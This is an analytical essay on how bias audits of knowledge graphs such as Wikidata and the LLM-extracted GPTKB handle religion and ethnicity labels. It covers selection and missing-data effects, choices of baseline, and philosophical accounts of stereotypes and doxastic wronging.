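Wikidata at least records who added what. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined GPTKB, a graph that has no editors. It consists of about 100 million triples extracted from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. Its makers asked the model for facts about one subject, then about each new name in the answers, repeating this until they had about six million entries.

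GPTKB gives an ethnicity for 49,799 people and a religion for 81,675, out of about 1.2 million. Another relation, "race", covers 395. These labels have no references, and there is no discussion page where Hanka could object to hers. In a sample of triples about people, another language model with access to web search results classified 74.2% as true, 6.5% as plausible and 19.3% as false. Ghosh and colleagues do not give separate figures for religion and ethnicity, so the labels for those could be more or less accurate than the sample as a whole.

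Even the definitions of the labels come from a model. On GPTKB's page for the relation "subjectReligion", the generated definition covers anything that is "associated with, practices, or adheres to" a religion, which would include a former Catholic who campaigns against the Church. One of the examples is a statue of Gandhi, listed under Hinduism. GPTKB's makers also merged relations with similar names, including "originalReligion" and "currentReligion", so the merged relation doesn't distinguish a convert's former religion from their current one.

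Ghosh and colleagues found that religion and ethnicity labels in GPTKB appear mainly for people whose fame is related to the label. Religion appears for bishops, rabbis and monks. "African-American", the most common ethnic label, occurs almost exclusively for activists, jazz musicians, victims of hate crimes, and politicians of the Reconstruction and civil rights eras. They find this reassuring and describe GPTKB as virtually free of sensitive content. That description is too generous, because the graph records the religion of 81,675 people. A label may be related to a person's fame without that person having consented to it, and a hate crime victim's ethnicity is relevant because of what the attacker saw or believed.

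The pattern also distorts any audit. Suppose a graph contains 100 Catholics, ten of them priests. If all ten priests have a religion label but only ten of the other ninety do, half of the recorded Catholics are priests, though the true share is one in ten and every label is correct. Wikipedia's old condition that a religion must be relevant to public life would have the same effect, although its purpose is to protect people. It would record a bishop's religion but usually omit a plumber's, which makes religious jobs look more common among believers than they are.

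### People whom the categories fit badly

Fisher and colleagues treated "Jewish" as an ethnicity and compared it with "African American", yet the second most "Jewish" occupation on their list is a religious one, rabbi, with 71 people. Another five rabbis have the ethnicity "African American". Those five are presumably both Jewish and Black, but the method treats "more Jewish" as "less African American".

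Filing Judaism under religion instead would not solve the problem. Jean-Marie Lustiger, the archbishop of Paris from 1981 to 2005, came from a Jewish family, converted to Catholicism as a boy, and insisted for the rest of his life that he was still a Jew. Many Jews disagreed. Under Wikidata's rule for ethnic groups, his own claim is enough, but it is not obvious that it should be. Many communities have their own rules about who belongs. Native American nations, for example, decide their own membership, whatever an applicant says. Self-identification therefore seems respectful but sometimes overrides the group's judgement.

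A religious label may also be true for only part of a person's life. Muhammad Ali grew up as a Baptist, joined the Nation of Islam in 1964 and later became a Sunni Muslim, but the triple has only "Islam". Wikidata editors can enter several values for the same person and give each a start date, an end date and a source. Fisher and colleagues are therefore only partly right about Wikidata when they say that fixed labels are a limitation of the structure of knowledge graphs and that any measure of bias inherits it. But TransE and ComplEx score bare triples, without dates or sources.

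Lapsed believers are harder to identify than converts, because people seldom announce that they have stopped going to church. If someone was confirmed as a Lutheran at fourteen and drifted away at twenty, an old newspaper may record the confirmation, but no source records that they left. Outdated religion labels are therefore more likely to list a faith someone has left than to omit one they have adopted.

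An editor could enter three ethnic groups for someone of mixed descent. An auditor comparing two of those groups must then count the person in both, leave them out, or assign them to one. After a person's death, historians decide how to classify them and may use categories the person would not have recognised.

Members of a dominant group often have no label. Nearly a third of the nationalities recorded in GPTKB are American, and white Americans greatly outnumber Black Americans, yet the most common ethnic label is "African-American", so the white majority must be mostly unlabelled. If an auditor compares people labelled African-American with everyone else, the second group includes Black Americans whose ethnicity nobody recorded as well as the white majority. Fisher and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two minorities, but this excluded the majority.

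### Who counts as a terrorist

Editors also have to make judgements about occupation, even though it seems more objective than religion or ethnicity. Tessa Verney Wheeler supervised major excavations in Wales in the 1920s, but when the Society of Antiquaries of London elected her a fellow in 1928, the space for her occupation on her certificate was blank. Baker and Mahal argue that Wikidata is poorly suited to recording careers like hers because it emphasises employers and formal posts.

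A more inflammatory case in the 2019 audit is "terrorist", which ranks nineteenth among the twenty occupations most associated with Islam as compared with Catholicism, with a score of 0.066. The copy of Wikidata contained 37 Muslims and one Catholic with this occupation.

"Terrorist" is an accusation or a verdict rather than an occupation, and people apply it selectively. Nelson Mandela was on an American terrorism watch list until 2008. It is also surprising that the table has only one Catholic, since the Irish Republican Army (IRA) carried out bombings for decades and its members were overwhelmingly Catholic. Editors may have given IRA members other occupations, or given them no religion because they saw the conflict as a national one, but the table cannot show which. A person is counted among the 37 only if editors both call him a terrorist and think his religion worth recording, and for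 jihadists the two decisions tend to go together. Those decisions could produce the association even if Catholics and Muslims committed political violence at the same rate.

Fisher and colleagues decline to fix a list of occupations that should be allowed to vary between groups, on the grounds that this depends on the application. That is a sensible answer for "imam". For "terrorist" there is an earlier question, namely whether the word belongs among the occupations at all. An auditor who reports it without comment passes on an editor's judgement as a fact about jobs. Dropping it silently would be no better, because a model trained on the graph has learned the association and a search panel might display it. (The same list has "human rights activist" in a higher place, with a score of 0.125. It is unlikely to be the entry that readers remember.)

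### Should auditors use these categories at all?

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object to treating race as a fixed attribute, like height. Drawing on sociology, they distinguish several meanings of the word: the identity a person holds, the box she ticks on a form, the race strangers see, the race she thinks they see, and her ancestry. These can differ for the same person. Researchers should decide which meaning their question concerns before they pick a column of data.

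For knowledge graphs, this advice sometimes favours ascribed labels over self-stated ones. If the worry is that a search panel portrays Jews as financiers, the auditor needs to know whom the public takes to be Jewish, and ascribed labels are roughly the right data. If the worry is that a recruiter's tool ranks Sorbs too low, she needs to know what the tool or the recruiter would infer about a candidate. To make a claim about Sorbs themselves, such as what they do for a living, she needs self-stated labels.

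The triples do not record whether a label came from the person, from a scholar or from no source at all, but an auditor can check the references. For a group of 1,588 people, she could check a random sample of 200 by hand and report how many had described themselves as Jewish, how many had been labelled by a scholar, and how many had an unsourced label. She could also delete the unsourced labels, retrain the model, and see whether "economist" still ranks high.

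Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that racial categories in the United States grew out of a hierarchy that put white people at the top, and that a system that uses these categories, even to correct unfairness, helps to keep them in force. But a system that ignores them cannot detect the inequality that the hierarchy produced. Benthall and Haynes propose that, instead of using official categories, a program look for patterns of segregation in the data, such as who lives near whom, and then try to treat the resulting groups fairly.

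Inferring groups from the data would suit a lender better than an encyclopaedia. In a knowledge graph, footballers link to clubs and bishops link to dioceses, so a program that looks for clusters of people is likely to group them by occupation, and measuring how strongly those clusters are associated with occupations would be circular. Inferred groups also miss the harm in the case of the Jewish economist, which arises because readers already associate the category "Jewish" with a libel. If a cluster closely matched an ethnic group, the program would have assigned an ethnicity to people who never stated one. Benthall and Haynes could fairly answer that the program need not name its groups, store them or publish them, whereas Wikidata does all three.

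The case for using the existing categories despite their faults is that discrimination works through crude categories, so crude categories can detect it. There is some mathematics behind this. Suppose that a fraction e of the people recorded in each of two groups really belong to the other group, and that the true shares of economists are p and q. The recorded shares are then (1 − e)p + eq and (1 − e)q + ep, and the difference between them is

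(1 − 2e)(p − q)

If the true shares are 2% and 1%, and a fifth of the labels are wrong, the auditor would find a gap of 0.6 percentage points instead of 1. Random errors shrink a gap but do not create one, so an auditor with bad labels would tend to understate the problem. That is tolerable in an audit meant to warn of a problem.

The argument depends on the errors being unrelated to occupation. If an editor guesses that a banker is Jewish because he is a banker, the error produces the association that the audit then reports. Selective labelling can also produce an association when every label is correct, as with the Catholic priests. The GPTKB findings suggest that labelling does depend on what people are known for, so the argument is weaker for knowledge graphs than for a census, where everyone gets the same question. A 20% error rate may be acceptable in a statistic, but the mislabelled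 people still have the wrong religion or ethnicity publicly listed under their names.

### How librarians handle it

Many librarians now add authors and artists to Wikidata, so they have had to decide this person by person. Lindsey and colleagues surveyed staff at libraries, archives and museums in 2021 and received 73 complete responses. Fifteen respondents said they recorded the ethnic group of living people, twelve said they recorded race, and nineteen said they recorded none of the listed characteristics. Religion was not on the list, but it came up in the answers under "other". Existing catalogue records and the people themselves, asked directly, were about equally common sources. Fourteen of the respondents who recorded ethnic group answered a question about references, and twelve of them said they provided references. That is a much higher rate than in Wikidata as a whole, though people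 who volunteer for a survey on ethics are probably more careful than most.

American Libraries (2022) reports that the three researchers recommended written policies, clear references and the explicit consent of living people. Hanselman acknowledged that leaving such information out of Wikidata might be the safest and most ethical course, but thought it unrealistic because so much is already there. Librarians also have a reason to want the labels, because without them it is hard to find the work of neglected groups in a collection or to notice that it is missing.

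In April 2022 a task group of the PCC, a cooperative of libraries that share catalogue records, recommended that cataloguers stop recording gender in their records of people's names and delete existing entries. If Wikidata's editors did the same with religion and ethnicity, nobody could run the audits described here on new copies of the graph, though models could still infer much of the removed information.

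## Do the numbers describe the world, the encyclopaedia or the model?

Roughly 60,000 people are Sorbs. A few are notable enough to have a Wikidata entry, and editors have recorded the ethnic group of only some of those few. A model trained on these records then makes predictions about everyone in the graph. The share of economists can change at each step, so the question "What share of Sorbs are economists?" has four answers: one for the whole group, one for its notable members, one for those whose ethnic group is recorded, and one for the model's predictions.

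Bias audits measure only a knowledge graph's labels and a model's predictions. When Fisher and colleagues reported 27 economists among 1,588 people labelled Jewish, they were counting labels, and their association score described a model trained on those labels. We cannot tell from either figure whether Jews are especially likely to become economists, or whether Jewish economists are especially likely to become famous.

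### Who gets an entry

An encyclopaedia is not a sample of the population, nor is it meant to be. Chekol and colleagues found that the most common occupation in Wikidata was researcher, at 20%, while only about 2% of Americans have a doctorate. Kraft and Usbeck attribute the gap to people's tendency to write about what is unusual. Chekol and colleagues give an explanation that is probably closer to the truth, which is that bots import people who have written scientific papers because the data are easy to get. They call this availability bias. They also describe interest bias, in which editors choose what to include according to their own interests, and their example is that the second most common place of death in Wikidata was a concentration camp. An auditor who counts the occupations of Jewish people in such a graph may partly be counting whichever jobs were listed in records of Nazi persecution.

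Race can also affect who gets an entry. In *Who Counts as a Notable Sociologist on Wikipedia?*, Adams, Brückner and Naslund (2019) asked whether minority scholars are rare on Wikipedia or rare in general. They checked which of 2,978 academics in 96 American sociology departments had Wikipedia pages. White sociologists were more likely to have one than non-white sociologists, and men more likely than women. Differences in rank, career length, citations and departmental reputation explained only about half of these gaps. The rest may come from editors' judgements, or from something the researchers did not measure, such as media coverage.

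Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023), in *"Too Soon" to Count?*, blame the editors more directly. They studied academics whose pages editors had proposed for deletion, and concluded that editors apply the rules on notability unevenly by race and gender. (The conclusion is disputed. XOR'easter (2023), in *How gender and race cloud notability considerations on Wikipedia*, a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper, was sceptical.)

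Wikipedia's coverage sometimes favours the minority in a profession. WIAReport's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026) describes a census of 5,825 biology professors at American research universities, in which 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had a Wikipedia biography. An auditor therefore has to check each field rather than assume that a minority is less well represented in the encyclopaedia than in the profession.

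### Whose ethnicity editors record

The next filter, whether a record lists an ethnic group, excludes far more people. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, downloaded the records of 6,505,428 people in August 2026. Only 78,065 of these records (1.20%) listed an ethnic group. Four groups made up about two thirds of the labels: African Americans (22.4%), Han Chinese people (18.2%), Ashkenazi Jews (14.1%) and Euro-Americans (12.8%).

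The download seems to be incomplete, because Chekol and colleagues had already counted 9,028,271 people in a copy from March 2021. Kronk does not explain the shortfall, so the true percentage may differ a little, but it is certainly small.

A small number of labels would do little harm if they were a random sample. Whether they are depends on why the others are missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases:

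- Labels are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the people concerned. The remaining labels are then a fair sample.
- Labels are *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on other things that are on record. For example, editors might record ethnicity more often for Americans than for Germans, but haphazardly within each country. An auditor could then compare people within one country. (The name misleads many researchers, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random*, point out, because the gaps can be quite systematic.)
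- Labels are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing value itself, even after the auditor has taken account of everything on record. This would be the case if editors wrote "Sorbs" for Sorbs but left the field empty for other Germans.

In symbols, let R be 1 if an entry gives the person's ethnic group and 0 if it does not, let Y be the ethnic group, and let X be everything else on record. Labels are missing not at random if

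P(R = 1, given X and Y) ≠ P(R = 1, given X)

Kronk first used a standard test, Little's test, to rule out completely random gaps. Kronk then took a random sample of 200,000 people and used facts such as gender, citizenship, birth before or after 1900, and number of Wikipedia articles to try to predict whether a label was missing. The gaps in occupation and citizenship looked "missing at random", while those in ethnic group and sexual orientation looked "missing not at random".

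As Kronk acknowledges, these tests can't prove that the gaps depend on ethnicity. That would require knowing the ethnicity of the people without labels. Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues (2025) warn in *Missing data in ecology* that assumptions about why data are missing are generally hard or impossible to check directly. With millions of entries, Little's test will also detect even a trivial departure from randomness, so a significant result doesn't mean the departure is large. Neither test measures whether editors are more likely to label a Sorbian economist than a Sorbian plumber, which is what an auditor of occupations most needs to know.

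There are other reasons to believe Kronk's classification, though. Sexual orientation is the clearest example. Of the 15,240 people whose entries give one, 75.5% are not heterosexual, compared with about 12% in the international surveys that Kronk used as a baseline. If we assume that everyone without a label is heterosexual, the figure drops below 0.2%. Neither figure is a plausible estimate for the population. For ethnicity, as Kronk notes, the second calculation isn't possible, because there is no default ethnic group to assign to everyone else.

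The likely cause is what Kraft and Usbeck call reporting bias. People leave out what seems obvious, so few texts state that a banana is yellow. An American newspaper may mention that an economist is Black where it would not mention that one is white, and an editor can cite only what somebody has written. Kronk's figures partly fit this explanation. African Americans outnumber Euro-Americans among the labels by about 1.75 to 1, although white Americans outnumber Black Americans by more than four to one. But the Han are the majority in China and have the second largest number of labels, so reporting bias can't be the only cause. A bulk import from a source that lists everyone's ethnicity would also produce many majority labels.

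### How 1% becomes 5.7%

Suppose a group has 10,000 members, of whom 1% are economists, and all of them have entries. Editors have recorded the ethnic group of 30% of the economists and 5% of the others:

| | Economists | Others | Share who are economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Members with a label | 30 | 495 | 5.7% |

The graph makes economists look almost six times as common in the group as they are, although every label in it is correct. The distortion is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of economists divided by the number of others:

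odds among labelled members = true odds × (labelling rate for economists ÷ labelling rate for others)

Here that is 1/99 × 6, or 6 economists for every 99 others.

The auditor would see a figure of about 5.7% whether 5.7% of the group are economists and editors label all members at the same rate, or only 2% are economists and editors label them at three times the rate of other members. Nothing in the graph distinguishes these cases, and a larger graph would make her estimate more precise without correcting the bias. To correct it, she needs outside data on either the true share of economists or the two labelling rates.

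Medical researchers face the same problem when patients drop out of a trial because they feel worse. *Methods for Addressing Missing Patient-Reported Outcome Data in Longitudinal Clinical Trials* explains that analysing such data generally requires assumptions based on external information, such as that patients who left the treatment group fared like those who never got the treatment. But the researchers at least know who their patients were. There is no official count of Sorbian economists to compare with, because Germany's census does not ask about ethnicity.

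An auditor could produce the outside figure herself by taking a random sample of entries and researching each person's ethnicity. Adams and colleagues did roughly this for their sociologists, using photographs and names among other clues. But this kind of guessing about strangers is what makes these audits objectionable. It is still an intrusion if she keeps the sample private, limits it to a few hundred people and deletes it afterwards, though it seems a much smaller one than adding the guesses to Wikidata.

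Well-meant attempts to fill the gaps can make the statistics worse. Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, matched a catalogue of 112 Black scientists to Wikidata and began registering a bot to add people from under-represented groups. This would make Black scientists easier to find, which is a good reason to do it. But a bot that labels Black scientists and not Black plumbers raises the recorded share of scientists among Black people, whatever the true share is.

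Comparing two groups cancels out editors' preference for economists only if that preference is equally strong in both. In the 2019 counts, the odds of being an economist were about 19 times as high for people labelled Jewish as for people labelled African American. For selection alone to produce that ratio, the combined bias in who gets an entry and who gets a label would have to favour economists about 19 times as strongly in the first group as in the second. That seems unlikely, although a smaller bias could easily account for part of the difference. For theatre directors the odds were only about three times as high, which selection alone could plausibly explain.

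### What the model adds

A model's predictions need not match the labels either. Chekol and colleagues trained TransE, the embedding model from the 2019 audit, on a small extract from Wikidata in which fewer than 1% of the footballers were women. They then added women until the footballers were almost evenly split and retrained the model. Of the 100 people it then ranked most likely to be footballers, 91 were women. For politicians, whom they could balance only partly, women made up 34% of the data and 47% of the model's top predictions. These results suggest that the model plainly contributes to the bias, although Chekol and colleagues argue that bias comes from the data and not from the models.

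Kraft and Usbeck found only one study that compared a model's bias with the frequencies in the original graph. The model in that study exaggerated those frequencies, but it is not clear how common this is.

Graphs extracted from language models are even harder to interpret. In GPTKB, which was extracted from GPT-4.1, Ghosh and colleagues counted 1.16 women for every man. The ratio is about one in the world, and in Wikidata it is 0.2 by the count they cite and 0.4 by Kronk's. Among GPTKB's politicians there were about three women for every man, which matches neither the encyclopaedia nor a typical parliament. Ghosh and colleagues think that GPT-4.1's training actively corrected for gender bias. That may be right, but GPTKB gives a gender for only about 22% of its people. If GPT-4.1 tends to state a politician's gender for women and omit it for men, this reporting bias would produce the same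 ratio without any correction.

Developers keep building on the encyclopaedia's selection. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) linked 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to Wikipedia passages so that developers can train language models to support their output with evidence. They report that 77% of the people in FactNet with a recorded gender are male, and that the resource inherits the biases of its sources.

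### When is an association a bias?

Even if an auditor knew exactly how many members of each group held each job, she would still have to decide which differences count as bias.

When Fisher and colleagues repeated their comparison of Jewish and African American people on Freebase, the two most "Jewish" occupations were rabbi and banker. (The column headings in that table must be swapped, since as printed they show 32 African American rabbis and no Jewish ones.) A rabbi is a Jewish religious leader by definition, so a model without that association would be defective. Banking is not tied to any religion by definition, and if Jews are more common in it in some times and places, the reasons are historical and include medieval restrictions that kept Jews out of many other trades.

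Janowicz, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, made a similar distinction with popes, generals and presidents. They took all the popes, American five-star generals and American presidents from DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, and ran a program that searches for general rules. It produced, with high confidence, the rule that anyone in each of these three jobs is male. All three rules fit the data perfectly, but for different reasons. Popes are male by definition, so the rule will also hold for the next one. The United States no longer uses the rank of five-star general, so that rule is true but has no new cases to apply to. The rule about presidents holds only because of history, and a program that applied it would give users the answer that a woman cannot become president.

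Many associations between religion and occupation fit one of these patterns. "Imam" is like "pope", and "banker" is like "president". "Holy Roman Emperor", which leans Catholic in Freebase, is like "five-star general", since the last emperor abdicated in 1806. Some cases fall in between. Wikidata listed 198 Catholics and no Muslims as church historians, although a Muslim can study the history of the church. Definitions can also change when institutions do. The Church of England had only male bishops until 2015, and a program that had learned that bishops are male by definition would have rejected the first female bishop.

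In *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020) propose training embeddings to ignore sensitive attributes by default, then restoring those attributes for an approved list of cases. The list could include "imam" and omit "banker". Somebody has to write the list, and this worries Janowicz and colleagues. Removing bias means applying social norms, which differ between countries, and they ask whether the same methods could serve censorship and manipulation. A government could declare the association between a persecuted minority and "political prisoner" a harmful stereotype and have it removed. The danger is smaller if engineers adjust a model's guesses and leave the triples alone, because the graph still records who went to prison.

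Kraft and Usbeck also distinguish what a graph records from what a model infers from it. They call a graph factual if it represents the real world, so a graph that contains only male American presidents is factual by this definition. But if a model infers from it that other people cannot or will not become president, the inference is wrong about the law and underrates those people. They conclude that knowledge graphs may be good sources of historical facts but are not fit for inferring various human attributes. They would prefer inferences to start from the world as it should be.

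This argument is convincing for questions about the future, but less so for gaps in the record. If Wikidata lacked the gender of a nineteenth-century president, "male" would be the right guess, and a model that assigned both genders equal probability would be less accurate. Hanka Brusk, the invented economist, already has an occupation, and imagining an ideal world won't reveal it. The argument is much stronger against a program that uses the same embedding to suggest careers to Sorbian teenagers.

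Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, distinguish three kinds of test. Descriptive tests concern the world as it is, and normative tests concern the world as it should be. Correlation tests do not specify which of the two a model should match. Their example is comparing how a language model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Association scores for religion and occupation are tests of the same kind. Wang and colleagues think such tests help find places to investigate, but are too vague to show when a model ought to distinguish between groups.

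They also reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. For religion this can't be right. In one of their own descriptive questions, a synagogue is hiring an executive director to plan its policies, and under American law it may limit its search to Reform Jews. (Descriptive questions have a drawback, which is that a model may fail them just because it doesn't know the facts. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness* (2026) leaves them out for this reason and uses only the normative ones.)

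### Compared with what?

To turn an association into a test with a right answer, the auditor has to state what an unbiased result would look like. Suppose that a model fills in missing occupations, and that it picks "economist" for 4% of Sorbs and 2% of Frisians, a ratio of 2. She could compare this with equal rates, with the real workforce, or with people notable enough for an entry. With invented figures for both groups, the three baselines give three verdicts:

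| Baseline | Economists among Sorbs | Economists among Frisians | Ratio | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | Same as Frisians | Same as Sorbs | 1 | Exaggerates the difference |
| Real workforce | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3 | Understates the difference |
| Notable people | 4% | 2% | 2 | Accurate |

Whether the model exaggerates or understates the real difference depends on how the gap is measured. In percentage points, the gap is 2 in the model and 0.4 in the workforce, so by that measure the model exaggerates the difference.

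Equal rates are the easiest baseline to use because they require no outside data. Fisher and colleagues seem to have them in mind when they write that we may wish "banker" and "engineer" to be neutral. The baseline makes sense for decisions in which a person's group should not count, such as ranking job applicants. It is an odd standard for an encyclopaedia, because a model would fail it by learning true facts about who did what.

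Workforce rates are a suitable baseline for a search panel that tells readers what Sorbs do for a living. They also fit the view of Adams and colleagues that Wikipedia is arguably not responsible for inequalities that it mirrors, though it is responsible for those that it adds. But a workforce can reflect decades of discrimination, and data from outside the encyclopaedia can be of poor quality. Shaik and colleagues used the world's population as their baseline, and reported that 84% of the scientists with a recorded ethnicity in Wikidata were white, compared with 18% of the world's population. As they acknowledge, this compares people from all periods with people alive today. It also compares scientists with the whole population rather than with the scientific workforce. Their figures for the world put Middle Eastern people at 24.57% by race but 5.55% by country. They state that Wikidata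 under-represents every group except white people, but their table shows Black and Asian people above their shares of the world's population.

Rates among notable people are the natural baseline for filling gaps in an encyclopaedia. Chekol and colleagues make a similar recommendation, to compare researchers with the athletes, politicians and other people whom an encyclopaedia covers. The auditor can't calculate these rates directly from the labels, because the labels cover a skewed sample of notable people. Notability also depends on past decisions by other institutions. Wikipedia's tests for academics include election to prestigious societies, and Adams and colleagues point out that some of these overwhelmingly elect white men.

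The disagreement between baselines also occurs with real data. The percentages in WIAReport imply that women make up about 41% of the American biology professors with a Wikipedia biography. That is too few compared with half, too many compared with the profession, where women are 36% of the professors, and far too many compared with everyone in Wikidata with a recorded gender, of whom Kronk found 29% to be women.

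The link between "economist" and "Jewish" can be judged only against a standard of equal rates, and by that standard the model is biased. The American census does not record religion, so it has no workforce figure for Jews. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of notable Jews and African Americans to see how many were economists.

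## Can a true statistic about a group's occupations still wrong its members?

Suppose an auditor reports that 1.7% of the people labelled Jewish in a copy of Wikidata are economists, as in the 2019 audit, and suppose every label is correct. A reader could conclude something about the data, that 27 of 1,588 records list "economist" as an occupation, or about Jews in general, that they tend to be economists. She could also meet Dora Feld, a hypothetical Jewish dentist, and assume that Dora is an economist.

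The figure supports the belief about the data completely, the belief about Jews weakly and the belief about Dora hardly at all. Some philosophers think the reader's only mistake is to believe more than her evidence supports. Others think she could wrong Dora even if her evidence were excellent.

### What counts as a stereotype

Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations about groups that people hold in a way that largely resists counter-evidence. Someone who believes that Midwesterners are unfriendly, but drops the idea after meeting a few friendly ones, had a false belief but not a stereotype. Someone with a stereotype would overlook friendly Midwesterners or treat them as exceptions.

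Blum thinks we should stop using the phrase "kernel of truth", which people sometimes use to defend a stereotype. A higher percentage of Jews than of Christians could be wealthy without most Jews being wealthy, but "Jews are wealthy" implies that at least a large majority are. By the same reasoning, the auditor's 1.7% can't support "Jews are economists".

Blum does not object to the statistics themselves, since we need comparisons of income, health and schooling to see how unjust a society is. In one of his examples, Latino pupils have the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. A teacher should not treat a particular Latino pupil as a likely drop-out, but she might be right to watch for early signs that he is struggling.

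In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly argues that stereotypes can be true. In one of her examples, the psychologist Lee Jussim told his Jewish parents-in-law that he studied the accuracy of stereotypes. When they asked for an example, he said that Jews are richer than other people on average, and they accused him of antisemitism. Blum could say that both sides had a point, because the claim about the average may be correct but is not the stereotype.

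Beeghly's other example shows what can go wrong if we define stereotypes as false. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the US Supreme Court narrowly upheld a law that made it harder for American fathers than for American mothers to pass on citizenship to children born abroad outside marriage. Justice Kennedy argued that the law did not rely on a stereotype, because mothers plainly have a better chance of bonding with the child. Justice O'Connor replied in her dissent that a stereotype can have empirical support and still be an impermissible basis for a law. Beeghly sides with O'Connor and proposes that stereotypes are "controlling ideas or images of social groups" that help to regulate a society, whether or not they are accurate.

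Beeghly's definition is more useful to an auditor. If stereotypes have to be false or misleading, an auditor can't be sure that a model has learned one about Jewish economists without knowing how common Jewish economists are, and no reliable figure exists. Under Beeghly's definition, the auditor would have to show that people have used the idea to control or exclude Jews, which is much easier given the history of the libel that Jews control money.

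Blum thinks a flattering stereotype is usually less bad than an insulting one, but he points out that history can change what a compliment means. The idea that Black Americans are good dancers, for example, comes from the image of the happy slave who was incapable of serious work. Even a harmless compliment makes a group's members look more alike than they are. Teachers who believe Asian Americans are good students may overlook those who need help.

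### From a table heading to a claim about Muslims

Beeghly can call some stereotypes true because people often express them as generics, which are sentences of the form "Ks are Fs" that state no proportion. An albino tiger, for example, does not refute "tigers are striped". She describes a theory by the linguist Ariel Cohen that distinguishes absolute generics, which are true if at least half of the Ks are F, from relative generics, which are true if Ks are F more often than other things are.

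"Jews are economists" is far from true as an absolute generic, even of the people in Wikidata. It is true of the 2019 data as a relative generic, at least when Jews are compared with African Americans. A speaker can therefore base the claim on a comparison, while listeners may take it to mean that most Jews are economists.

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie describes a kind of generic that people accept on even less evidence. People accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", although very few mosquitoes do, because the trait is dangerous. According to Leslie's theory, as summarised in Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, people treat the group as having an essence that predisposes its members to the trait, and do so more readily when the trait is bad.

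Suppose an auditor compares the labels "Islam" and "Catholicism" and prints the results under the heading "top Islamic professions". The heading does not mention Catholicism, the model or the labels, so it reads as a claim about what Muslims do. If Leslie is right, the 37 people behind the entry "terrorist" could be enough for readers to accept "Muslims are terrorists", while the entry "human rights activist" would not lead them to a similar generalisation.

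A heading such as "occupations that the model associates more with 'Islam' than with 'Catholicism'" would be clumsier but more accurate, though it might not be enough. In *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, Saul questions the now common view that generics play a special role in social injustice. "Many Muslims are terrorists" is not a generic, but it is at least as bad as "Muslims are terrorists", which is.

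Psychologists have a related dispute about Jussim's claim that most stereotypes are fairly accurate. Bian and Cimpian argue that his evidence concerns people's estimates of percentages, so it does not vindicate stereotypes if they are generic beliefs. In reply, SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* points out that Bian and Cimpian have no data on how many stereotypes are generic. That is a fair objection to a claim about stereotypes in general, but it doesn't help an auditor whose heading is a generic statement.

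Even a true generic can mislead people about causes. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, whom Beeghly discusses, argues that "women are submissive" suggests that women are submissive by nature, when the real cause may be that men have power over them. "Jews are economists" could similarly suggest something about Jewish nature and hide the laws that once kept Jews out of other occupations. Beeghly replies that we can't assume everyone who uses a generic has such an explanation in mind. In studies she cites, teenagers and adults often explained differences between the sexes by upbringing. An auditor who knows the history can add a sentence about it.

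### Can a belief wrong someone?

To wrong someone is to give them a legitimate complaint, and it need not involve harm. A husband who has an affair wrongs his wife even if she never finds out. Basu uses a similar example to argue that we can wrong people by what we believe about them. Philosophers call this doxastic wronging.

Basu's main case is Spencer, a waiter who believes a Black diner in his section will tip worse than the white diners. He cites studies that found a real difference in average tips and insists he is only following the facts. Basu wants to explain what is wrong with Spencer's belief without accusing him of bad reasoning or ill will.

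Basu rejects the view that Spencer does nothing wrong unless he acts on his belief, for example by giving the diner worse service, and offers two more cases. In the first, a hermit finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev and decides that Sanjeev smells of curry. The two will never meet, and Sanjeev happens to have been cooking curry, so the belief is harmless and true. In the second, a security guard believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the handbag she is carrying, but he dislikes his employer too much to stop her. Basu thinks that we would object to such beliefs if they were about us, whatever the believer did next.

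She also considers whether the fault lies in the believer's mind, such as a bias that makes people quick to believe bad things about a group. She accepts that this explains many cases but thinks it leaves out what Spencer believes about the diner.

The cases of the hermit and the guard are good evidence that we care about beliefs even when nobody acts on them. But neither man has real evidence for his belief, so the cases don't show that a well-supported belief can wrong someone. Only Spencer's belief is supported by statistics, and Basu asks her readers to assume that he commits a wrong. She says her aim is to make room for the idea, and she leaves it to later work to explain which beliefs about race wrong people. Her paper therefore does not settle whether Dora has a complaint.

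A common objection is that we can't choose our beliefs, so we can't have a duty to avoid them. Basu answers that some philosophers think we control our beliefs by responding to evidence, and that others deny that moral duties require voluntary control. Enoch and Spectre raise a different objection in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. They separate a belief from its causes and effects, and deny that the belief itself wrongs anyone. In Dora's case, we would have to set aside the reader's laziness in not asking Dora what she does, and any remark about money the reader later makes. It is not obvious that Dora would then have much to complain about.

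Dora might say that the reader failed to see her as an individual, which Blum counts as a fault of all stereotyping. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), Beeghly calls this complaint "disarmingly slippery" and considers four things it might mean. One is that people judge others by false generalisations, but that can't explain Dora's complaint if the generalisation is true. Blum accepts that we don't always owe people this attention, for instance when we pay a cashier. Perhaps no single explanation covers every case. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that Beeghly's latest book describes the wrongs of stereotyping as many and diverse.

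### Do moral stakes raise the standard of evidence?

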